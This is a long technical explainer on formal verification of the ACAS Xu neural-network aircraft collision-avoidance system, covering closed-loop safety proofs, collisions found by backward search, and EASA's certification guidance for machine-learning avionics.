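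Boniol and colleagues see a further advantage of the diagrams in checking properties that relate several variables. Their example requires a clear-of-conflict advisory when the intruder is directly behind the ownship and no faster. Reluplex could express this too, since "intruder speed minus ownship speed is at most zero" is a linear condition. The diagrams are more useful for nonlinear conditions, such as two aircraft passing within 500 ft of each other, because a program can evaluate any formula at each grid point.

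The same is true of the table itself. A program can visit every state and test the property there, although Boniol and colleagues call direct verification of the tables computationally prohibitive. They measured an average of 123 microseconds for a random look-up on a desktop computer, so checking one table of 90 million states would take about three hours. The program would have all five scores, so it could test properties 1 and 2 exactly as Katz and colleagues wrote them.

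## From correct outputs to safe encounters

Correct individual outputs do not guarantee that the two aircraft stay apart. An encounter can last a minute or more, and each turn changes the state from which the system chooses the next advisory. Property 3, for example, allows any turn when the intruder is directly ahead. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder.

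Closed-loop verification covers the whole repeating cycle:

1. The system measures the state of the encounter.
2. The network for the current τ and previous advisory gives a new advisory.
3. The ownship turns at the advised rate for one second, while the intruder also moves.
4. The new positions and headings become the next state.

The aim is to prove that no sequence of such steps ends in a near mid-air collision, where the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time. For the turn advisories, that usually means a distance ρ below 500 ft while τ is 0.

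Most of these studies use a simple model in which each aircraft keeps a constant speed v and changes only its heading φ:

dx/dt = v cos φ, dy/dt = v sin φ, dφ/dt = u

Here x and y give the aircraft's position and u is its turn rate. In one second, with u in radians, the aircraft moves v sin(u)/u forward and v(1 − cos u)/u sideways. At 600 ft/s, a strong turn moves it 599.7 ft forward and only 15.7 ft sideways, but the change in heading carries over to the next second. The new positions and headings then determine the network's next inputs: the two angles and the distance, which is

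ρ = √((x_int − x_own)² + (y_int − y_own)²)

The square root and angle calculations are nonlinear, so a solver like Reluplex cannot check the whole loop in one query. A program also cannot try every sequence of advisories, because five choices each second for a minute make about 10^42 sequences.

### Following the encounter forward

Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop safety for their simplified systems, HCAS and VCAS. They divided the possible states into small cells and used the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that each network might give in each cell. HCAS needed 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries, which took 227 hours of processor time, or about 55 microseconds per query. Each query was fast because a network's output is easy to bound over a tiny range of inputs.

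The rest of the method tracks which cells an encounter can reach:

1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin, before the system has acted.
2. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, compute a box that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
3. Mark all cells that overlap these boxes, plus those at the edge of sensor range, where a new intruder may appear. They replace the previous set.
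4. Repeat until the set includes a near mid-air collision or stops changing.

If the set stops changing without including a collision, the system is safe for all future time, because each further second would produce the same set.

The method includes some encounters that cannot happen, because it assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell can occur at every point in that cell, and it extends each result to whole cells. A safe result is still a proof of safety, but a collision it finds may be one of these impossible encounters.

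For VCAS, the proof guarantees at least 390 ft of vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost, provided the pilot accelerates exactly as expected. If the acceleration may differ by up to 5 ft/s² in either direction, the guarantee drops to 101 ft, just above the limit. At 6 ft/s² the proof fails. For HCAS, the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart horizontally.

These proofs depend on narrow conditions. In VCAS, the intruder is assumed to fly level. In HCAS, the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, both aircraft follow their expected turn rates exactly, and "clear of conflict" means flying straight. (The HCAS networks in the previous section used 200 ft/s for both aircraft.) Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety in initial tests with equal speeds. In the analysis, approximation errors gradually brought the intruder closer than it could really get, and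 a slower intruder offsets this effect.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the public networks over their full range of speeds. They worked backwards from collision states, which greatly reduces the search because few states are collisions.

They also rounded the state before passing it to the network. In the first attempt, they rounded positions to a 500 ft grid, headings to 1.5 degrees and speeds to 100 ft/s. States that round to the same values get the same advisory, so the network only has to be run once for each set of rounded values. This method needs no solver and works for a network of any size.

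The search then goes as follows:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small pieces. Each piece covers a range of positions, headings and speeds, with one last advisory and with τ either fixed at 0 or counting down. The first attempt had 1,267,200 pieces.
2. Take one piece and run the motion backwards for one second, using the turn rate of its last advisory. With a known turn rate this calculation is exact.
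3. List the rounded states that overlap the result. Run the networks on each and keep only the states in which a network really gives that last advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain.

If no states remain, the aircraft cannot reach that collision. If the search reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft, where the networks are not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the rounding finer and searched again.

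They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision under these conditions is strong evidence against the networks, because noise and delay cannot have caused it. A proof of safety under such favourable conditions would meet only a minimum requirement.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replay without rounding confirmed it. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail, two from this search and two from later ones with restricted speeds:

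| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Vertical situation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | same altitude | the ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range but is too slow to get clear |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | same altitude | the ownship turns into the path of an intruder that would have missed it |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | τ starts at 75 s | the ownship keeps turning right in the last few seconds |
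| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | same altitude | the advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The last of these probably comes from how the network receives the direction to the intruder. This input runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so it jumps from one end of the range to the other when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, which is exactly when the advisory switched.

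### A collision caused by the advisories

The second encounter in the table is the most worrying. The intruder starts behind the ownship and to its left, flying in nearly the same direction and almost ten times as fast. From the published starting values, one can calculate that on straight paths the intruder would cross behind the ownship and pass it on the right, about 4,300 ft away. No turn is necessary. The networks nevertheless gave these advisories:

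| Time | Distance | Direction to intruder | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | 165° (behind, left) | clear of conflict |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | 166° | weak right |
| 30 s | 31,859 ft | −158° (behind, right) | weak right |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | −120° | strong right |
| 58 s | 3,418 ft | −107° | weak right |
| 60 s | 1,299 ft | −101° | strong right |
| 61 s | 254 ft | −77° | near mid-air collision |

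The networks advised a weak right turn 47 times in a row, towards the side where the intruder was going to pass. By the end, the ownship had turned 88.5 degrees to the right.

Simulations can easily miss such a failure, because they usually compare the total number of collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents many collisions and causes a few still looks good by this measure.

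But these failures are rare. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each under the same favourable assumptions. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, about 17 encounters per batch, or 1 in 88,000, ended in a collision. When their altitudes differed, there was fewer than one collision per ten batches. In the same-altitude failures, the intruder averaged 998 ft/s and the ownship only 133 ft/s. Random simulation found no same-altitude failure with an ownship faster than 452 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

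Three of the four published encounters also involve an intruder faster than the roughly 1,013 ft/s that the ACAS Xu standard covers. The fourth intruder, at 390 ft/s, is well within that limit, so the extreme speeds explain only some of the failures. Bak and Tran chose each advisory by the lowest raw score, without the online costs that ACAS Xu adds in flight. Their result shows that the public networks are unsafe by themselves, but the complete system might behave differently in these encounters.

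In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that no one had proved that the 45 networks prevent a collision from every starting state. The encounters that Bak and Tran found rule out such a proof for these networks over the full range of speeds.

### What rounding adds

Rounding only helped to find these failures, but in a proof it is part of the system being proved safe. Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They used a finer grid of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, which required checking 3.7 million pieces and took 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the same networks with unrounded inputs, so an aircraft would need to round its measurements in flight to benefit from the guarantee, as it would with the safety net of Christensen and colleagues.

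Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 ft/s cross the whole 1,000 ft width of the danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between checks. With a slightly different starting distance, a check would happen while they were inside the zone, so an undetected collision is unlikely, but the proof does not rule one out. They suggest enlarging the sets of states to cover the time between checks.

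Rounding the inputs greatly reduces the computation needed. Bak and Tran repeated the HCAS analysis for the larger public networks, with the same fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, and proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds. Their computer had 128 virtual processors, so the proof took at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for HCAS. But the HCAS result is stronger because it holds for networks that receive unrounded inputs.

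### Ten scenarios and a benchmark

Proofs without rounding are possible for the public networks if the starting region is small. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) defines ten encounters in which the aircraft start on a collision course at the same altitude. The speeds and headings are fixed, but the ownship may start anywhere within 5,000 ft to either side and 200 ft forward or back of its nominal position. Two tools, NNV and nnenum, followed all possible paths forward, and each proved all ten encounters safe.

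A set of states can straddle the boundary between two advisories, so the tools have to split it and follow each part with its own advisory. If a program doesn't record which part belongs to which advisory, it has to consider every combination. In an example from the paper, recording this reduces the number of sets after ten steps from 781,250 to 512. An earlier method based on simple intervals proved safety for only 75% of the starting area in seven of the ten encounters.

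On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took 39 hours. Much of the difference comes from how the tools handle the equations of motion. NNV bounds the nonlinear equations, while nnenum replaces them locally with a linear model based on simulations, which probably makes nnenum's guarantee less strict. In two of the ten encounters, the tools disagreed about an advisory at one step and computed different paths from then on, though both found the ownship safe.

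These ten proofs are compatible with the failures that Bak and Tran found because the proofs cover only ten combinations of speed and heading. They also use only the five networks for τ = 0 and assume a new advisory every two seconds instead of every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present the encounters as test cases for tools and do not claim to cover all possible states.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed a more gradual benchmark with eight tests. The easiest ones vary only one or two features of the encounter, such as the intruder's starting position, and the last one varies the positions, speeds and headings together. They ran a million simulations of each test. With both aircraft at the same altitude and an intruder flying straight, the first test produced 2,333 collisions and the last one 8. (The paper labels its rates both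 as percentages and as collisions per million. Only percentages make sense, because many of the values are below 1 and a million runs cannot produce a fraction of a collision.)

Sheikhi and Bak believe that fully verifying the last test is beyond current tools. Simulated collisions already show that the public networks fail it, so the test would be more useful for better networks, where the answer is still unknown.

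For ACAS Xu, the annual competition for verification tools still tests only single outputs, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

### Are the tables safe?

The closest thing to a proof about the real tables concerns the vertical advisories of ACAS X for large aircraft. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, analyses this version as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) extends the work.

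The table has 29,212,664 regions between its grid points, too many to include in a hybrid model. Jeannin and colleagues therefore left the table out at first and worked out where each advisory would be safe. Suppose the advisory is to climb at a rate of at least v_t, and the ownship currently climbs at a lower rate v. If the pilot accelerates at the minimum rate a, the height gained after t seconds is:

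- a t²/2 + v t, until the ownship reaches the target rate
- v_t t − (v_t − v)²/(2a) after that

Any pilot who follows the advisory flies at or above this path. The ownship is therefore safe from any intruder that stays more than 100 ft below the path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. For example, suppose an ownship in level flight has to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s). Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, it gains 461 ft in 20 seconds. If horizontal separation is lost at that moment, the ownship will clear any level intruder less than 361 ft above the ownship's starting height.

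Jeannin and colleagues proved these safe regions correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, then compared them with the advisories the system gives. Speeds, accelerations and distances are symbols in the formulas, so the same proof works for later versions of the table.

The comparison showed that the system's advisory is sometimes outside its safe region. Such an advisory may still be harmless if the system corrects it in time, even if it would be dangerous for the pilot to follow it forever. The 2016 paper therefore adds regions in which a later advisory can still prevent a collision.

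Some conflicts are expected, because the designers accept a small risk of collision in return for fewer alerts. If the best advisory under this trade-off leaves a 1% risk, as in the invented example from the first section, an attempt to prove that no collision is possible will fail even though the table works as its designers intended.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the same idea to an earlier set of VCAS networks. They looked for states in which a network gives an advisory that no later advisory can correct, even though a better one is available. A network that never does this will avoid every intruder that was avoidable at the start. Closed-loop safety therefore reduces to a property of single outputs, which Reluplex can check once straight lines replace the curved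 boundaries of the safe regions.

Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 queries, or 9.4%. Most involved clear-of-conflict advisories. The straight-line boundaries slightly enlarge the unsafe regions, so some of these advisories may be harmless. The queries also concentrate on dangerous states, so 9.4% is not the share of encounters that would end in a collision.

None of these studies establishes whether the ACAS Xu turn tables are safe. The backward search seems well suited to checking them, because a table read at the nearest grid point is already a rounded system. Replaying the four encounters with the prototype table would show whether the table also fails in them or the networks introduced the failures. A safety proof for the table would also apply to any system that exactly reproduces its advisories in every rounded state.

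### Delay, noise and other aircraft

The outcome of a closed-loop proof depends heavily on what it assumes about the pilot, the sensors and the other aircraft.

Response delays matter most in the vertical systems, where a pilot carries out the advisory. In the climb example, a pilot who flies level for five seconds before reacting clears only intruders less than 236 ft above the starting height, compared with 361 ft without the delay. Jeannin and colleagues allow for delays of five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a strengthened one.

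Pilot delay can also lead the network to reverse its advisories at the wrong time. With a three-second delay, Julian and Kochenderfer could no longer prove VCAS safe. If the network advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb, the ownship may pass above the intruder. The network then advises a climb, just as the pilot starts to descend. They could prove the system safe again after adding a rule against reversing the advisory more than once. The rule is in the conventional code around the network, so they did not need to retrain the network.

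The proof failed when Julian and Kochenderfer added sensor errors, allowing the measured position in HCAS to be wrong by up to 5% of the distance to the intruder. The calculation also took about a hundred times longer. Many cells now allowed both strong left and strong right, whatever the previous advisory, so the analysis had to include encounters in which the system reverses its advice every second. They suggest penalising reversals more heavily. These closed-loop studies also leave out the weighted scores that ACAS Xu uses to handle uncertain measurements.

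The intruder's freedom to turn may matter most. The original HCAS proof fails if either aircraft's turn rate varies even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerts. The retrained networks were safe with variations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often. This is still a small allowance, since the HCAS table was designed for an intruder that can turn at up to 1 degree per second.

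In the last test from Sheikhi and Bak, an intruder that turned at a constant rate collided with the ownship in 411 to 599 of a million simulations, compared with 8 when it flew straight. A faster intruder that deliberately turns towards the ownship can always cause a collision, so no system could be safe against every intruder. A proof therefore has to assume limits on the intruder's behaviour, and the guarantee no longer holds if a real aircraft exceeds them. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) criticise earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X for restricting the intruder's manoeuvres too severely.

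All the closed-loop proofs described here involve a single intruder. With two, the ownship may have to approach one in order to avoid the other. As a step towards this case, Julian and Kochenderfer calculated how long HCAS could ignore an intruder and still avoid it. They proved safety for intruders that start outside a circle reaching from 2,000 ft behind the ownship to 11,600 ft ahead. With a smaller circle, reaching only 10,000 ft ahead, the proof failed. The result shows that the system has some room to deal with another aircraft first, but not that it can avoid both.

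## EASA's guidance on machine learning

Even with all of these proofs, a manufacturer could not fly the network until it convinced an aviation authority that the software does its job and that its engineers would have caught any mistakes during development. In Europe, this authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which lists objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval.

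### Requirements, code and weights

Manufacturers normally develop avionics software to DO-178C, a standard built around requirements. Engineers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link each one to lines of code and to tests. A reviewer can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented, as well as code that no requirement calls for and that may do something unintended.

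Requirements cannot be traced to specific parts of a neural network as they can to lines of conventional code. If conventional software has to ignore intruders beyond a certain distance, a reviewer can find the line that compares the distance with the limit. A public ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and constants, and no group of them corresponds to "do not advise clear of conflict when the intruder is close and directly ahead". Training adjusts all of them together, so changing one weight to correct one encounter also changes the scores in others. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe such functions as inferred from data instead of hard-coded from requirements.

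Test coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. Engineers measure which parts of conventional code their tests have run, and treat code that no test reaches as a warning sign. But the code for a ReLU network is a short loop, and one or two inputs run all of it, whatever the weights are.

A look-up table can't be traced line by line to requirements either. But each entry belongs to one encounter state, so an engineer can find the entry that caused a bad advisory and correct it without affecting the rest.

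### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements through design to code, and the right side goes up through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. For machine learning, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed a W in 2020. The first low point is training, and the second is converting the trained model into aircraft software. The peak between them is a separate check of the trained model.

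For an ACAS Xu network, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirements | give the table's advisory throughout a stated range of encounters |
| Data management | check the table's entries, rescale the inputs, set aside test data |
| Learning process management | choose the number of layers, the loss function and the acceptable errors |
| Model training | fit the weights |
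| Learning process verification | measure errors and prove properties of the trained network |
| Model implementation | convert the network for the flight computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | check the converted network on that computer |
| Independent data and learning verification | confirm that the data and the checks covered the whole range |
| Requirements verification | test the complete collision-avoidance system |

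Learning assurance is the evidence these steps produce. Much of it refers to the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model is meant to work. EASA notes that one limit of this domain may depend on another, as in the ACAS Xu standard, where the maximum distance between aircraft is greater for head-on encounters.

The aircraft also has to detect inputs outside this domain. That can be difficult for camera images, but EASA considers it relatively simple when there are few input variables. ACAS Xu only has to compare a handful of numbers with their limits, but it also needs a safe response when one is out of range. It can treat an intruder that is too far away as clear of conflict, but not one that is faster than any in the training data.

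### The objectives

EASA numbers its objectives by topic. LM stands for learning management and IMP for implementation. For each objective, EASA also describes the kind of evidence it expects to accept. These are the ones that matter most for an ACAS Xu network:

| Objective | What the applicant should provide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | numerical bounds on generalisation | learning theory or a large test set |
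| LM-10 | verification of the trained model against its requirements | requirements-based tests, with an analysis showing that they cover every requirement |
| LM-11 | analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | effects of changes in the data, starting weights and training settings |
| LM-12 | verification of the trained model's stability across the whole domain | cases with disturbances such as sensor noise |
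| LM-13 | verification of its robustness in adverse conditions | edge cases, inputs outside the domain, adversarial inputs |
| IMP-06 | verification that conversion preserved the model's properties | specific methods, such as formal methods |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | verification that the converted model is stable and robust | cases like those for LM-12 and LM-13 |
| IMP-11 | verification of the integrated model against its requirements | tests on the target computer and with the sensors and other subsystems |

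Which of the earlier results count towards LM-10 depends on the requirement chosen. If the requirement is that the network agree with the table, comparing the two at every state in the table is strong evidence. Elsewhere EASA asks only that performance checks cover all pairs of domain parameters, and this comparison covers every combination of all the parameters. The ten properties from 2017 would contribute much less, because Katz and colleagues did not trace them to any aviation requirement.

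LM-11 concerns the training procedure as well as the network it produces. Christensen and colleagues, for example, trained each network five times and kept the best. Under LM-11, the other four would matter too, because large differences among the five would suggest that the good result depended on luck.

LM-12 is demanding because it covers the whole domain, not just five points as in the 2017 robustness tests. The advisory has to change somewhere in the domain, so the criterion must allow some small disturbances to change it. EASA lets the applicant set the acceptable levels, provided the disturbances are realistic for the domain. For ACAS Xu, the applicant could require that sensor noise change the advisory only to one that the table gives in a neighbouring state. The box-by-box proofs described earlier come close to this.

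None of these objectives requires a proof that the aircraft stay apart during an encounter. Such a closed-loop proof would support the requirements for the complete system, at the top of the W, where EASA relies on conventional methods.

### Bounds on generalisation

A model generalises well if it performs about as well on new inputs as on its training data. EASA defines the generalisation gap as

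G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the error on the training data and E_out is the error to expect in operation. One bound from learning theory that EASA quotes holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

G < √[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit.

The formula gives a loose bound for ACAS Xu, even though training data is plentiful. One public network has 13,305 weights and biases. Using that number for d is probably too low for a network with six hidden layers, but if the network learned from 2.7 million states and δ is 0.01, the bound is already about 17 percentage points. A network with a 2% error rate in training could then have an error rate of up to 19% in operation. Lowering the bound to one percentage point would take about 1.65 billion training states per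 network.

EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and allows applicants to derive bounds from a large test set instead. If engineers draw a million test states at random from the encounters expected in operation, then by Hoeffding's inequality the true error rate is within about 0.16 percentage points of the measured rate, with 99% confidence.

This is still an average, and a 2% error rate is harmless if the errors are all near boundaries between two reasonable advisories but dangerous if they are all in head-on encounters. One approach EASA suggests for the safety assessment is therefore for the applicant to find the regions where errors concentrate and add protection there, as the safety net for ACAS Xu does.

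### Where formal methods enter

EASA mentions formal methods in two main places. For robustness (LM-13), it calls them promising but says they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It suggests using them to search for adversarial inputs and retraining the network with these inputs added. This is closer to how Katz and colleagues used the counterexample to property 8 than to how they used their proofs.

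The remark about local evaluations is fair for large image networks but too pessimistic for small ones. Julian and Kochenderfer covered the whole range of states of the HCAS networks.

EASA's wording is stronger for IMP-06, where it expects specific methods, such as formal methods, to be necessary. The task is to show that the converted network on the aircraft still has the properties of the trained one. Suppose a solver has proved that, throughout some region, the cost of clear of conflict is at least 0.010 above the cost of the best turn. The engineers then switch to a simpler number format for the flight computer and prove that this changes each cost by at most 0.002. The cost of clear of conflict is still at least 0.006 higher, so the network still advises a turn everywhere in the region. If the original margin had been only 0.003, the proof would not carry over. Checking the converted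 network in this way addresses a weakness of the Reluplex results, which assume that the network computes in exact arithmetic.

EASA describes requirements-based tests as necessary for the final check against requirements (IMP-11). Even a perfect proof about the trained network would not replace them, because it would not show that the computer receives the right inputs, uses the right one of the 45 networks, or finishes in time.

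ACAS Xu networks have an advantage at this stage because they are small enough to run on ordinary processors. EASA points out that existing hardware guidance does not cover the peculiarities of graphics processors, which many larger models need.

### Qualifying the verifier

If an applicant replaces some tests with a solver's proofs, the solver becomes part of the safety argument. If it wrongly reports that a property holds, an error in the network could go undetected. Aviation therefore requires tool qualification, which is evidence that a tool works well enough for the trust placed in it. The general standard for this is DO-330, known in Europe as ED-215.

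The requirements for a tool depend on the damage it could do if it were faulty. They are strictest for a tool that can put an error into the flight software, such as a code generator. They are usually lighter for a tool that can only miss an error, but they can increase if the applicant uses its results to skip other checks.

Training software produces the weights that the aircraft will use, so it resembles a code generator. However, an applicant that thoroughly verifies the finished network needs to trust that software less. Under objective LM-03, EASA asks applicants to state what they rely on the training environment for and to qualify it accordingly.

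Research solvers would need considerable work to meet this standard, particularly because of the rounding errors described earlier. If the solver produces proof certificates, the applicant may only have to qualify the much simpler program that checks them.

### The argument for a network with a safety net

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues designed their network and safety net to make certification easier as well as to save memory. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, then applied assurance cases to ACAS Xu. An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and supports each of those with evidence. For the hybrid system, it could look like this:

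| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The table is the right reference | the published standard and simulated encounters |
| The network gives an allowed advisory in every box that is not on the safety net's list | solver proofs |
| The safety net contains the table's entries for every box on the list | direct comparison with the table |
| The aircraft uses the safety net in exactly those boxes | conventional code review and tests |
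| The converted network behaves like the one the solver checked | evidence for IMP-06 |

Together, these claims would support the conclusion that the hybrid gives an allowed advisory everywhere in its domain. The argument is fairly simple because the network's errors matter only where the solver failed to detect them. Gabreau and colleagues based their own version on a draft industry standard. They caution that they interpreted the draft freely and that parts of their version may have to change.

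EASA's rules for surrogate models also apply fairly naturally to the ACAS Xu networks. A surrogate is a fast model that imitates a slower, more accurate one, typically a physics simulation. An ACAS Xu network likewise imitates a reference table, but to save memory rather than time. Objective SU-01 covers the accuracy of the reference itself, so an applicant would have to account for the near mid-air collisions that occur in simulation when the table is used. Objective SU-02 covers the uncertainty that the imitation adds. EASA warns that strong discontinuities can be a problem, and Julian and colleagues had this difficulty with the abrupt penalty on the clear-of-conflict advisory.

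In EASA's guidance, a "safety net" is an example of a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects a problem with the model's output. The ACAS Xu safety net does not need this detection, because engineers work out before flight where the network fails.

### Is the generalisation gap zero?

The table lists every state on the grid, and the network trains on all of them. For two reasons, this does not establish that the network by itself has no unseen inputs and therefore no generalisation gap.

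One is that real encounters fall between the grid points. Rounding the inputs avoids this problem, but it changes the system.

The gap also depends on how often each state occurs. For example, a network might be wrong in 1% of clear-of-conflict states and 20% of turn states. If 95% of the table's states are clear of conflict, its error on the training data is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. If dangerous encounters are split evenly between the two kinds of state, its error there is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. The gap is then 8.55 points, even though every state the aircraft meets was in the training data.

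The claim is correct for the complete system of Christensen and colleagues, which rounds its inputs and corrects every error on the grid, so both error rates are zero no matter how often each state occurs. For the system of Damour and colleagues, both rates are also zero if any advisory from a corner of the box counts as correct, but only for τ = 0 and the two fixed speeds they studied. In both cases the gap is zero because the system makes no errors relative to the table, which requires the safety net. LM-04 is an objective for the trained model, so the applicant would have to persuade EASA to consider the network and safety net together.

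Training on the whole table also conflicts with another objective, because it leaves no states for testing. For safety-related applications, EASA wants a test set that shares no data points with the training set. The rules for surrogates allow test data to come entirely from the reference model, so engineers could repeat the dynamic programming on a shifted grid and test the network on those states. This would also directly measure the errors between the original grid points.

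### Which systems EASA will accept first

Even a good argument may not be enough, because a failure would be so serious. Aviation standards assign software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially accept supervised models, the type used for ACAS Xu, only at level C or below, because experience is limited and methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives are not yet available, according to the agency.

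This could exclude an ACAS Xu network. Manufacturers normally develop TCAS software to level B. If a drone's safety assessment assigned the same level to its collision-avoidance software, EASA would at first not accept a neural network for that software, however good the proofs.

The safety net probably doesn't solve this problem. In conventional systems, an independent backup can justify a lower assurance level for the main component. EASA does not allow such reductions inside the "AI/ML constituent", which contains the model and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A backup outside the constituent might qualify, but it would have to avoid collisions without the network. If an aircraft can carry such a backup, for instance the exact diagrams of Boniol and colleagues, there is less reason to use the network.

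The guidance also depends on how much authority the system has. At Level 1, the system assists a human who makes and carries out the decisions. At Level 2, it can act by itself while a human supervises and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority. Issue 02 covers only the first two levels. ACAS Xu is at Level 1 if it advises a remote pilot, and at Level 2 if it turns the aircraft while the pilot can intervene. A drone that keeps avoiding traffic after losing its radio link would seem to need Level 3.

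### Research for EASA

Two projects tested whether applicants could meet these objectives. In ForMuLA (2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, studied the use of formal methods for learning assurance. They concluded that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment.

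Ground staff use these estimates to plan maintenance, so the consequences of an error are less immediate than those of a wrong turn advisory from ACAS Xu. The project therefore shows that the methods work on an industrial network, but not that they are sufficient for a flight-critical one. EASA and Collins also concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

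MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, used ACAS Xu as one of three test cases. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) gives a different target for each:

| Test case | Target |
|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech | 10% word error rate |
| Detecting damage to aircraft in photographs | 95% accuracy |
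| ACAS Xu | a model that fits the look-up tables completely |

The first two targets allow errors, while the third allows none. The public networks fall well short of a complete fit. The consortium compared several ACAS Xu models and data sources, some open-source and some from Airbus.

The consortium also used ACAS Xu to test methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two qualities. None of the methods it tried could isolate even a few of these factors, and all required careful interpretation by experts.

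These difficulties matter less for ACAS Xu than for photographs or speech. EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes and counting the data points in each. A regular grid passes this test by construction, but counting the points cannot show whether the grid is fine enough.

The MLEAP Consortium found that, for some measures from learning theory, models with better values generalise worse. This is another reason to prefer an exhaustive comparison with the table wherever possible.

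### What is binding

Issue 02 is not binding, and EASA states that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. EASA may still refer to it in the documents that set out what a particular applicant has to show. The binding rules are the EU's ordinary aviation regulations, which apply whether or not a system uses machine learning.

EASA has started to turn the guidance into regulation. It published a proposed amendment on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The consultation ran for three months, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, and EASA intends it as a general framework for aviation. A second proposal, due in 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace, would apply this framework to the rules for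 each area of aviation.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the guidance for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds Level 3 systems, including operations with no human present, as well as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The addition of Level 3 is the most relevant change for ACAS Xu because it could cover drones that have to avoid traffic without a pilot's supervision.

Industry is writing its own standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out what a new standard would need to cover. Pagetti shows how the new standard would fit between existing ones. Engineers would define the system's requirements as usual, use the new standard for the data, the model's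 design and its verification, and then return to DO-178C to turn the model into software.

The draft of ED-324 went out for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) give a target publication date of June 2026, while a EUROCAE list of deliverables gives 31 December 2026. Publication alone would not make the standard binding. Authorities would first have to recognise it as an acceptable way to comply with their rules, and even then applicants could usually propose another.

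The FAA has taken a less detailed approach. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles instead of numbered objectives. It favours working within existing rules, starting with lower-risk uses, and treating models that are fixed before flight separately from those that keep learning in service. (EASA does not currently accept models of the latter kind at all.)

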